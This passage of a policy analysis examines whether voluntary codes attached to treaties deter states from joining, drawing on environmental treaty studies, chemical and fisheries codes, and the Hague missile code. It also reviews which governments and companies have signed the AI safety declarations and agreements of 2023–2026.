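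Dropping the variable for meetings could have made targets look more important in explaining low membership, because treaties with targets were more likely to require regular meetings, and treaties that required them tended to have fewer members. But the published study reports that its main results held when the researchers put meetings and unanimity back in, so this can't be the whole explanation.

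The published study also seems to code some treaties differently from the working paper. The working paper's three types of dispute settlement add up to 139 treaties, with almost no overlap. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features*, a catalogue of data on environmental agreements, gives 120 for the published study. At most four treaties left the dataset, too few to explain a fall of 19. The recoding may have affected the estimate for targets, though neither version says so.

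The two estimates differ less than the labels "significant" and "insignificant" suggest, because both are negative and their intervals overlap widely. Quantitative targets probably keep some states out, but the result gives only a rough idea of how many because it moves from 13% to 30% with reasonable changes to the model.

### Following each country's decision

Another approach is to track each country's decision on each treaty, year by year. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, did this for about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. A country stays in the data for a treaty until it ratifies, which produces about 538,000 observations. This method can account for a country's wealth, its political system, and which of its neighbours have already joined.

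Spilker and Koubi called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantitative targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement. The odds that a country would ratify in a given year were almost 24% lower for a hard treaty than for a soft one. If each of 160 countries had a 1% chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year, the treaty would have about 29 members after 20 years, whereas a hard one would have about 23.

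This may not contradict the finding that dispute settlement attracts states, because Spilker and Koubi's measure combines features that may have opposite effects. All five hard treaties in their list of examples have both targets and dispute settlement. If targets deter states more than dispute settlement attracts them, hard treaties will have fewer members. Spilker and Koubi report similar results when any one of the three features is enough to make a treaty hard, and infer that any of the three deters ratification. That does not follow, because about three-quarters of the treaties have targets, and targets alone could produce the result.

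Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, separated the features again, using 154 countries and 178 agreements from 1950 to 2011.

| Feature | Bernauer and colleagues | Spilker and Koubi | Koubi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative targets | Fewer ratifications | Deter, as part of a "hard" treaty | Deter |
| Monitoring and enforcement | No clear effect | Deter, as part of a "hard" treaty | Attract |
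| Dispute settlement | More ratifications | Deters, as part of a "hard" treaty | Attracts |
| Assistance | More ratifications | Attracts | Attracts |

The three studies' agreement on targets and assistance is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Spilker and Koubi took their coding of treaty features from the data behind the 2013 study, and Koubi and colleagues took most of theirs from Spilker and Koubi. Any mistake in the original coding of the treaties would affect all three.

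The studies also treat each agreement as open to every country, which is doubtful for some agreements. The 2013 sample, for example, includes a European convention on transporting animals. If few countries outside Europe could realistically join, its small membership is weak evidence about its terms. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, found that countries were two and a half times more likely to ratify regional agreements than global ones. They too concluded that agreements' characteristics were the main influence on participation.

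### What this implies for a voluntary code

Of these features, only quantitative targets consistently deter states from joining. The targets are binding, so a voluntary code on the same subject should normally deter fewer states.

The implications depend on how firmly the code is attached. These datasets would not distinguish a treaty that mentions a code in its preamble, or prints one in an annex without duties, from a treaty with no code, so the studies provide no estimate for either form. Researchers could produce one, since the 2013 data are public in *Dataset on Depth vs. Participation* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013). The Laval catalogue lists dozens of features that researchers have recorded, but not attached voluntary codes. One team reviewed 2,280 agreements and found that 150 mention human health in the preamble. Researchers could search for mentions of voluntary codes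 in the same way.

A duty to open a contact office is closer to something the studies measured. Like monitoring and dispute settlement, it sets up a procedure without requiring a particular result. When researchers examined monitoring and dispute settlement separately, neither clearly deterred states from joining. But monitoring and dispute settlement in these treaties usually concern the conduct of governments, whereas a complaint against a company may anger an industry with influence over the government.

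Evidence on lobbying suggests that such an industry might not prevail. Bellelli and colleagues found that environmental lobbying made participation more likely, while industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect. If this also holds for codes of conduct, campaigners' support for a code could matter more than companies' opposition to it. But industries may fight a code aimed directly at them harder than they fight an average environmental treaty.

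Koubi and colleagues' main finding is that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that let non-state groups, including campaigners and business associations, attend the members' meetings. Some codes share this feature. For an otherwise average treaty, such access raised the chance of ratification in a given year by about three percentage points. Governments evidently do not avoid every agreement that gives campaigners a role. But attending a meeting is much less threatening than bringing a complaint, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about contact offices.

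The results also suggest that negotiators could offset the loss of members from a burdensome code by offering assistance. In the 2013 model, a treaty otherwise expected to attract 50 members would attract 35 if it set quantitative targets, and about 63 if it also offered assistance to all members. The exact figures are not very reliable, for the reasons already given, but a government worried about the cost of a contact office would plausibly object less if others paid for it.

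### Prior consent for hazardous chemicals

Trade in hazardous chemicals is a rare case in which governments first ran a procedure voluntarily and then made it binding. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme adopted its voluntary London Guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both organisations added the procedure, called prior informed consent, to their codes.

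The procedure was meant to help countries that lacked the means to test dangerous imports. When governments had banned or severely restricted a chemical to protect health or the environment, the two organisations could add it to a list and circulate information about its risks. Each importing country then stated whether it would accept the chemical, accept it under certain conditions or refuse it. Exporting countries were expected to make their companies follow these decisions, but had no legal duty to do so.

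A government took part by naming a national authority to handle the correspondence. About 150 had done so by September 1998, when governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention, which made the procedure binding on its parties. An exporting party must ensure that its companies follow other parties' import decisions and must notify the importing country before the first export of a chemical it has banned or severely restricted at home.

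The convention took effect only in February 2004, after reaching the required 50 ratifications. It had about 110 parties by late 2006 and has more than 160 today. The present total suggests that the binding rules delayed most participants in the voluntary procedure from joining, although a comparison in 2004 would have suggested that the rules kept most of them out.

Governments had little reason to join quickly at first, because the voluntary procedure continued alongside the convention until February 2006. Until then, a country could still receive information and announce its import decisions without ratifying. Once the procedure ended, a government that wanted exporters to have a legal duty to respect its decisions had to join. Importing countries gained more from the change than exporting ones, because most of the new duties fell on exporters.

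The years under the voluntary procedure may have made the treaty easier to join, because most governments already had an authority in place and knew how much work the procedure involved. A country without that experience might have hesitated longer. If so, the number of parties reflects both the success of the voluntary procedure and the appeal of binding rules, and the comparison does not cleanly separate the two.

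Although the convention came to have more parties than the voluntary procedure had participants, the United States, a major chemical exporter, is not among them. It took part in the voluntary procedure and signed the convention in 1998, but has never ratified it. Ratification would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would also have to change the laws on pesticides and industrial chemicals. Spilker and Koubi found that countries requiring such a supermajority were less likely to ratify environmental treaties.

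The case is also relevant to the fear that voluntary codes become law. Nine years after introducing this procedure, governments adopted a treaty to make it binding, which took effect more than five years later. But the treaty bound only the governments that ratified it, and the United States remained free to refuse even though it had taken part in the voluntary version. Governments with less economic power might find it harder to refuse.

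The Rotterdam Convention uses the weakest form of attachment, because its preamble only mentions the London Guidelines and the FAO pesticide code favourably. This evidently did not prevent wide membership, but most of the states concerned had already worked with both codes for years, so the mention gave them nothing new to object to.

### A fisheries code that includes a treaty

In fishing, governments adopted the binding text first. The FAO's governing conference approved the Compliance Agreement in November 1993 to stop fishing vessels from escaping conservation rules by registering in countries that did not enforce them. A country that accepts the agreement must authorise its vessels before they fish on the high seas, keep a record of them and ensure they do not undermine international conservation measures.

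Two years later the same conference adopted the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. The code covers much more than the agreement, including fish farming, trade, research and the management of coastal waters. Under its first article, the code is voluntary, but the Compliance Agreement forms "an integral part" of it. A voluntary code therefore incorporates a treaty, the reverse of the arrangement that the MAI negotiators considered. The agreement binds only states that formally accept it, so endorsing the code does not make a state a party to the agreement.

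The code appears to have had much more support than the agreement. The FAO had more than 170 members when its conference adopted the code without opposition. The agreement needed only 25 acceptances to enter into force, but it did not reach that number until April 2003, and it still has only about 45. One of these is the European Union's, which covers all of its member countries, so the agreement applies to roughly 70 states.

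Much of this gap comes from how states expressed their support. A government endorsed the code by going along with a decision at a conference its delegates were already attending. To accept the agreement, it had to make a separate decision at home, prepare a legal document and perhaps pass a law. Some governments that had no objection to the agreement may never have completed these steps. A fairer comparison would count only governments that took a separate step to endorse the code, but no such step was required.

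The Compliance Agreement also mattered little to many FAO members, because they had few or no vessels on the high seas. Others could accept similar duties by joining the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which also requires countries to control their vessels on the high seas and has more than 90 parties. Low acceptance of the Compliance Agreement is therefore poor evidence that governments refuse binding rules on fishing.

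Endorsing the code did not guarantee that governments would act on it. The FAO regularly sends its members a questionnaire about how they are applying the code, and many have not answered. A government willing to join a consensus may not be willing to spend its officials' time on carrying it out. That reluctance matters for an attached code with procedural duties, because those duties legally require officials' time.

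### Why these pairs do not isolate an attached code

Both pairs compare a voluntary text with a binding one. Attaching a code to a treaty is different, because the treaty is binding either way and the question is whether adding a voluntary text changes who joins. Suppose that 150 states follow a voluntary procedure and 100 join a treaty that makes it binding. The difference of 50 may be due to the burden of binding rules, but it is not evidence of whether 95 or 105 states would have joined if the treaty had also required them to endorse a code.

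The texts in each pair also differ in content. The Rotterdam Convention added duties for exporters, and the fisheries code covers many subjects that the Compliance Agreement leaves out. Even a perfect comparison of membership could not separate the effect of legal force from the effect of these differences.

The pairs are more useful for judging whether an endorsement requirement would have been a serious obstacle. Nearly every country that might have accepted the Compliance Agreement had supported the fisheries code at the FAO. If the agreement had also required them to endorse the code, most would only have had to restate their position. Such a requirement seems likely to deter states mainly when they had no part in adopting the code, or when endorsement brings new duties. The OECD Guidelines raised both problems for non-members in the 1990s, so the fisheries code is a more favourable case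 for requiring endorsement.

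## Which states have joined the AI agreements and voluntary codes so far?

No AI agreement so far requires a state to endorse a voluntary code for companies before it can join. Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI and a series of non-binding declarations. They have mostly kept their codes for developers in separate documents.

The treaty among these agreements is the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It has a companion method for risk assessment, which is voluntary, so states can join without accepting it. The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are codes for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and neither is attached to a treaty. The European Union's code of practice is tied to EU law but has no state signatories.

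The Paris call for AI safety and security (9 November 2026) comes closest to attaching a code to an agreement between states. Governments and companies signed the same text, which contains promises by both, so a government that signs also endorses what the developers promise. The opening paragraphs refer approvingly to the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. In a treaty, these references would count as a mention in the preamble, strength 1 on the five-point scale, but the Paris call is non-binding.

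The counts below are for the dates shown, and several of the texts remain open to new signatories.

| Date | Text | Legal form | Addressed to | States | Companies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | Voluntary code | Developers | G7; 49 countries and regions in a supporting group by May 2024 | About 20 had reported on their practices by mid-2025 | China |
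| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding declaration | Mainly governments | 28 and the EU | None | Russia |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Non-binding declaration | Mainly governments | 27 and the EU | None | China |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary code | Developers | None | 16 at launch | Most Chinese developers |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Governments | At least 13 and the EU had signed by May 2025 | None | China, India (not eligible to sign) |
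| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Non-binding declaration | Mainly governments | 58 to 61 | None | United States, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code linked to EU law | Developers | None | About 26 by August 2025 | Meta |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Non-binding declaration | Mainly governments | 88 countries and international organisations | None | No leading AI state |
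| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Non-binding declaration | Companies, governments and UN members | 22 leaders | None | United States, China, United Kingdom, France |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary code | Companies | United States only | 6 | Microsoft |
| November 2026 | Paris call | Non-binding declaration | Governments and developers | 6 (9 on a Dutch list) | 10 (9 on the Dutch list) | United States, China, Google, Meta |

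### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Nine states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, signed the convention when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU signed the same day, so most of Europe's larger countries are not listed individually. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Ukraine in May.

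The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so by mid-2025.

Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped negotiate the convention could sign it. China and India are not among them. They can accede only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. Their absence is therefore not evidence of what they think of its terms.

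Each party must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks that other companies' AI systems create, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose. It must declare its choice and can change it later.

According to press reports at the time, the United States pressed for a treaty limited to public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. Giving governments a choice allowed both to sign. The list of signatories therefore probably understates how many governments would have refused a firm duty to regulate companies. The declarations should be more informative, because they will show which governments preferred the looser option.

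The companion method, HUDERIA, has four steps: analysing the context in which a system will operate, consulting the people it may affect, rating the likelihood and severity of harm to their rights, and planning how to reduce that harm. The convention requires parties to have some way of assessing such risks but does not mention HUDERIA. A party may use the method, adapt it or replace it with its own.

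The Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, two months after the first ten signatures. Those ten signatories therefore signed before the method was final, and at least four more states signed afterwards. HUDERIA evidently did not deter those four, but it could hardly have done so, because states may ignore it.

### The Hiroshima code and its supporters

The G7 countries published their code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its eleven recommended actions include testing models before and after release, publicly reporting their capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, protecting models against theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The accompanying principles allow each country to apply them in its own way.

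Japan launched a Friends Group for the wider process in May 2024 with 49 members, including the EU, and the group has since passed 50. Most members belonged to the OECD or the EU, but Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also joined. A government that joins supports the aims of the process but does not have to open a contact office, hear complaints or pass any law.

Singapore supports the Hiroshima process but has stayed out of the OECD's investment Declaration. Supporting the process requires almost nothing of Singapore, but its support still makes it less likely that recommendations to companies kept it out of the Declaration.

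Developers can follow the code even if their government does not support it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies answer a common questionnaire about their practices, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. Any pressure from the system falls on the companies that report, so governments that support the code risk little embarrassment.

### Summits and the 22 leaders

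The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first joint statement on frontier AI risks to include both the United States and China. It committed governments to research and co-operation but contained no code of conduct. At the next summit, in Seoul, the hosts separated government commitments from company ones. Governments issued a ministerial statement, while 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks specifying the level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model.

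The February 2025 summit in Paris was broader. Its statement, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), reports participants from more than 100 countries and lists openness and sustainability as priorities alongside safety. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counts 58 signatory countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gives 61. China and India signed, and India co-chaired the summit. A year later, in New Delhi, 88 countries and organisations endorsed another non-binding declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed in Paris.

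The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. It demands that companies accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

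According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the call, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The call is not binding and creates no institution. Its supporters can ask for mandatory tests without yet having to impose any, which makes it easier to sign than its language suggests.

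### What the Paris call asks

President Macron's government arranged the Paris call at a meeting of about 50 people, most of whom attended by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared aim of making advanced AI safe and widely available, then sets out three groups of commitments.

Governments, researchers and developers first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments.

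The second group concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

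The third group covers warnings and incidents. Signatories want faster reporting of serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and agree to explore whether a new mechanism for co-operation would help. Governments also commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers to report risks without retaliation.

A state that signs therefore makes some promises about its own conduct. Officials would have to run the whistleblower channel, as they do the OECD Guidelines' contact offices, but governments have no legal duty to set up such a channel. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's announcement sets no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

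### Six states or nine

Two official copies of the Paris call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society organisations. According to this copy, the declaration remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

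The list of six is more credible. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the countries whose leaders took part, and these countries and France are the nine on the Dutch list. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) distinguishes the leaders who took part from the six states that signed. Stanciuc also counted six on the evening of 10 November, after the Dutch page appeared.

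An early list of participants may have circulated as a list of signatories. Global News, drawing on the Canadian government's release, named Japan as an endorser, and Canada updated its page later that day. But the Dutch government may have been working from a later text, because its copy names "verification" as a priority, as the Élysée's does, while the Canadian version omits the word. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are best treated as unconfirmed.

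Their leaders' later statements support the same conclusion. According to Libnanews, the Finnish president expressly confirmed his country's support for the declaration. The British government confirmed only that its prime minister had taken part, and he offered the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. Neither the British nor the Japanese government announced a refusal.

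The Paris call brought in only one new state, France, the host. The other five had already backed the September call. The remaining 15 countries behind the September call are missing from both Paris lists, but none of their leaders was reported at the meeting. Germany, for example, had already asked companies to accept mandatory testing, which goes further than anything in the Paris text, so its absence is poor evidence that commitments by companies deterred it.

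### Companies that signed without their governments

The home governments of most companies that signed the Paris call did not sign it. The table uses the Canadian list, the only one to include Sakana AI.

| Companies | Home country | Did its government sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | No |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No |
| Domyn | Italy | No |
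| Sakana AI | Japan | Unconfirmed |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes |

A state that wants safer American models can therefore cite promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not the US government endorses them. This weakens one reason a state might want the US in the agreement. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and only its home government can easily turn that promise into law.

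Similarly, at the Seoul summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' commitments, while China took part but did not sign the ministerial statement. In September 2026, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* reported that the heads of major AI firms, including some American ones, had pleaded with the United Nations to set controls on the technology.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Because states cannot sign the code, it is evidence of how companies respond to voluntary standards backed by law, not of which governments would join an agreement.

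The United States is the only government in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, October 2026) welcomed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", released by the White House and leading companies, as a path towards self-regulation. This may be the same accord under another name or a separate document.

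Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris call, while Microsoft signed the call but was not one of the accord's six companies. Companies, like governments, may accept one sponsor's standard but not a similar one from another.

### What the refusing governments said

Governments have seldom explained why they did not sign. The table separates the reasons they gave from what those reasons seem to be about.

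| Government and text | Reason given | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Paris statement, February 2025 | None on the day; the vice-president's speech criticised heavy regulation and ideological interference | Regulation as such, and possibly content |
| United Kingdom, Paris statement, February 2025 | Too little practical clarity on global governance, and too little on national security | Content, as too weak |
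| United States, proposed G7 group, autumn 2026 | Preferred its own approach; found the plan vague and feared bureaucracy | Sponsor or forum, and content |
| United States and China, September 2026 call | None in the document | Unknown |
| United States and China, Paris call, November 2026 | None reported | Unknown |

The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vice-President Vance's speech at the summit is the best available guide to its reasons. Aktuálně.cz reported that he wanted rules that support the technology rather than suppress it, and Hemmadi's *U.S. claims AI for its own* (2025) describes him as criticizing European regulation. The declaration regulated nothing, so Vance's complaint was either about what such texts might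 lead to or about the other signatories the United States would be joining.

The British government, by contrast, objected that the statement asked too little. On the day of the summit a spokesperson said that discussions were continuing. The government later explained that the statement had not been clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and had not dealt sufficiently with national security. The sceptics of the 1990s investment talks had expected the opposite problem, that a code would deter states by asking too much. Britain's explanation may have been partly diplomatic, since signing would have put it at odds with the United States.

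American officials gave fuller reasons in autumn 2026. France had proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that the United States asked the other members to wait for its own assessment and refused to join them in a statement. A White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France could then publish only a summary in its own name. All seven countries had endorsed the Hiroshima code three years earlier, when the United States had a different president.

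These objections concerned the G7 group, not the Paris call. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, so the United States was not boycotting the discussion.

The United States does not seem to object to the main ideas in the Paris call. Its own accord calls for outside auditors and better internal controls at companies. The United States has also pursued exchanging incident warnings, but directly with China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in September and left chip export controls out of it. Five days later, the United States announced an incident channel between the two countries, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

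This suggests that the US government cares more about the forum than about the principle of voluntary standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The September 2026 call is for UN members to explore an institution of roughly the kind he opposed.

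The content of the Paris call could still have been an obstacle. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, and governments acknowledge that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale harm. The White House Accord relies on companies to supervise themselves. A government could accept the Accord's auditors and still refuse to sign a text that envisages a role for regulators and courts.

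China's reasons are harder to infer. El Balad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة* notes that the September document does not explain why China and the United States are missing. China signed at Bletchley and at Paris in 2025, and it has proposed a world AI organisation of its own. It may prefer a forum where it has more influence, but it has not given this as its reason. Its absence may not mean it refused, since no Chinese official appears among the reported participants in the November meeting and it is unclear whether Macron invited any.

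### Why the totals are hard to compare

The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsements, the September call 22 and the Paris call six, while the texts became more specific about what developers should do. The falling totals do not by themselves show that commitments for companies keep states away.

But their hosts, dates and procedures also changed. New Delhi was a large summit that the Indian government had prepared for a year. The Paris call came from a single meeting, and its count of six signatories dates from the first two days. Those six were about two-thirds of the nine leaders reported to be there. The 2025 Paris statement had 58 to 61 signatories, but the summit had participants from more than 100 countries, so the share that signed may have been smaller than for the Paris call.

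The same governments have also moved in and out of these texts.

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed, as host |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed, as co-host |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026 call | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
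| Paris call, November 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Unconfirmed |

The United States signed the first two under President Biden and refused the third three weeks after President Trump took office. The change of government is the obvious explanation for the refusal, but it does not explain why the Trump administration then signed in New Delhi. The Indian host or the milder text could explain that decision, but one case is not enough to tell which. China signed the first of the two Paris texts but not the second, although France hosted both.

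None of the six texts in the table required states to endorse a separate code before joining, so their totals cannot show how such a requirement would affect which states join. The Paris call is the only one that both companies and states signed. They signed on the same day, so a state that stayed out could have done so because of the developers' promises, the governments' promises, Macron's role as host or a short invitation list.

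## Would a required safety code keep states out of a frontier AI agreement?

No AI agreement yet requires states to endorse a separate code before joining, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose governments negotiate a binding treaty on sharing warnings. Each party must tell the others within 24 hours when a frontier model on its territory escapes its developer's control or causes serious damage. It must also keep an office open day and night to send and receive these warnings. The negotiators add a voluntary safety code, which asks developers to test their models before release, report serious incidents to their government and let outsiders evaluate their most capable systems.

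| Strength | How the treaty would treat the code |
|---|---|
| 1 | The preamble welcomes it |
| 2 | An annex prints it and imposes no duties |
| 3 | Each party must also run an office that promotes the code and hears complaints about developers |
| 4 | A state must endorse the code in order to join |
| 5 | States that endorse the code share technical reports and help with testing models only among themselves |

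Safety warnings would be a poor benefit to reserve for states that accept the code. If a model were copying itself across borders, the parties would want every country to shut it down, including those that had refused the code, so a threat to withhold the warning from them would not be believable. Technical reports and help with testing are easier to withhold.

The treaty requires governments to disclose incidents with or without a code, so a government that cannot accept this duty will stay out either way. The code therefore affects the decisions only of governments that would accept the duty but not endorse the code, and of governments that would join only because of the code.

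### Does the evidence from commerce carry over?

In investment and trade, voluntary codes seem to have deterred few of the states that wanted what an agreement offered. An AI treaty might be different, because endorsing the OECD Guidelines reveals no military secrets, whereas reports on what a frontier model can do might help a rival. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that states may be especially reluctant to join high-stakes AI agreements, for fear that others will cheat secretly or that inspections will expose state secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add that the major powers share an interest in safe aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in regulating AI partly conflict.

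Few governments would value incident warnings as highly as the market access that drew states into the WTO, so a smaller burden than the WTO's could keep them out of a frontier AI agreement.

Governments do not generally avoid treaties on strategic subjects. Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* covers 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States signed the treaties on security, crime and diplomatic relations at about eight times the rate of a comparison group, which excluded human rights and environmental treaties and included many commercial ones. But the security group includes treaties against people smuggling and the financing of terrorism, and joining these puts few governments' secrets at risk. The commercial treaties include agreements on coffee and sugar that many countries had little reason to join. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about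 AI.

### The Hague Code and the states it was meant for

The Hague Code of Conduct, which governments adopted in November 2002, is a closer match because it is a voluntary code about a military technology. According to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, subscribing states promise to show the greatest possible restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. They also agree to describe their missile and space-launch policies every year and to announce launches in advance. The code has no inspections or penalties. Because it is free-standing and addresses governments, it is evidence of whether states will endorse a sensitive text. It is only indirect evidence of what happens when negotiators attach such a text to a treaty.

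Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, count 93 subscribing states at the start. The number rose to 130 by October 2008 and to 145, about three-quarters of the world's states, when Qatar subscribed in March 2024.

But several of the states that mattered most stayed out. At the launch, the Dutch foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, regretted the absence of China, India, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran, according to Dawn's *Missile code of conduct signed*. Iraq had joined by 2011, under a new government, and India joined in 2016. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Syria are still outside. Recent subscribers include Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and São Tomé and Príncipe, which have no ballistic missiles and so nothing to announce under the code.

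Some states with missiles did subscribe, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Subscribing did not force them to disclose everything at once. The United States reportedly did not agree to announce most of its launches until 2010.

The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the governments that refused gave different reasons. China argued that the transparency measures should be voluntary, although nothing in the code was legally binding. India complained that the code did not properly distinguish missiles from rockets that launch satellites. A Pakistani official said the code ignored Pakistan's security concerns and the negotiations had been discriminatory. Iran later voted against a UN resolution on the code to protest that governments had negotiated it outside the UN.

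China's objection is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that a government may resist being expected to disclose information regularly, even when disclosure is not legally required. Governments could likewise resist a safety code that called for annual reports on each model, but might not resist one that only recommended testing. Pakistan and Iran complained about the negotiations, and similar complaints could arise whatever the code contained.

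The prospect of a better reputation has not persuaded China to subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct. nonproliferation.eu's *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (2024) argues that subscribing would fit the image China presents of itself as a responsible nuclear power, but China has had that option since 2002 and has not taken it. De Hoop Scheffer, a supporter of the code, thought the absent states saw little to gain from transparency. That is a guess, but China's long absence is consistent with it.

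### Why India changed its mind

India helped negotiate the Hague Code and then stayed out for more than thirteen years. By 2016 it wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of states that coordinate their missile export controls and admit new members by consensus. It had applied in June 2015, according to *India Signs Hague Code of Conduct on the Way Into Missile Technology* (Roychaudhury, 2016), but Italy blocked the application that October over an unrelated matter. India announced that it had subscribed to the Hague Code on 2 June 2016 and became the MTCR's 35th member on 27 June.

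The timing suggests that India subscribed to the code partly to ease its entry into the MTCR. The Hindu reported that the Indian government's spokesman, when announcing the decision, also said India was "on track" to join the MTCR. *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (Arms Control Today, 2016) cites an official familiar with the bid, who said one of India's main reasons for joining both the code and the MTCR was to strengthen its case for entering the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports.

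Subscribing to the code was probably not a strict condition of MTCR membership, because Brazil was already a member without having subscribed. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås, 2016) describes a longer process in which India brought its export controls into line with the MTCR's, beginning with a joint statement with the United States in 2005. The code had also become easier for India to accept, because India was already giving Pakistan at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests under a separate 2005 agreement.

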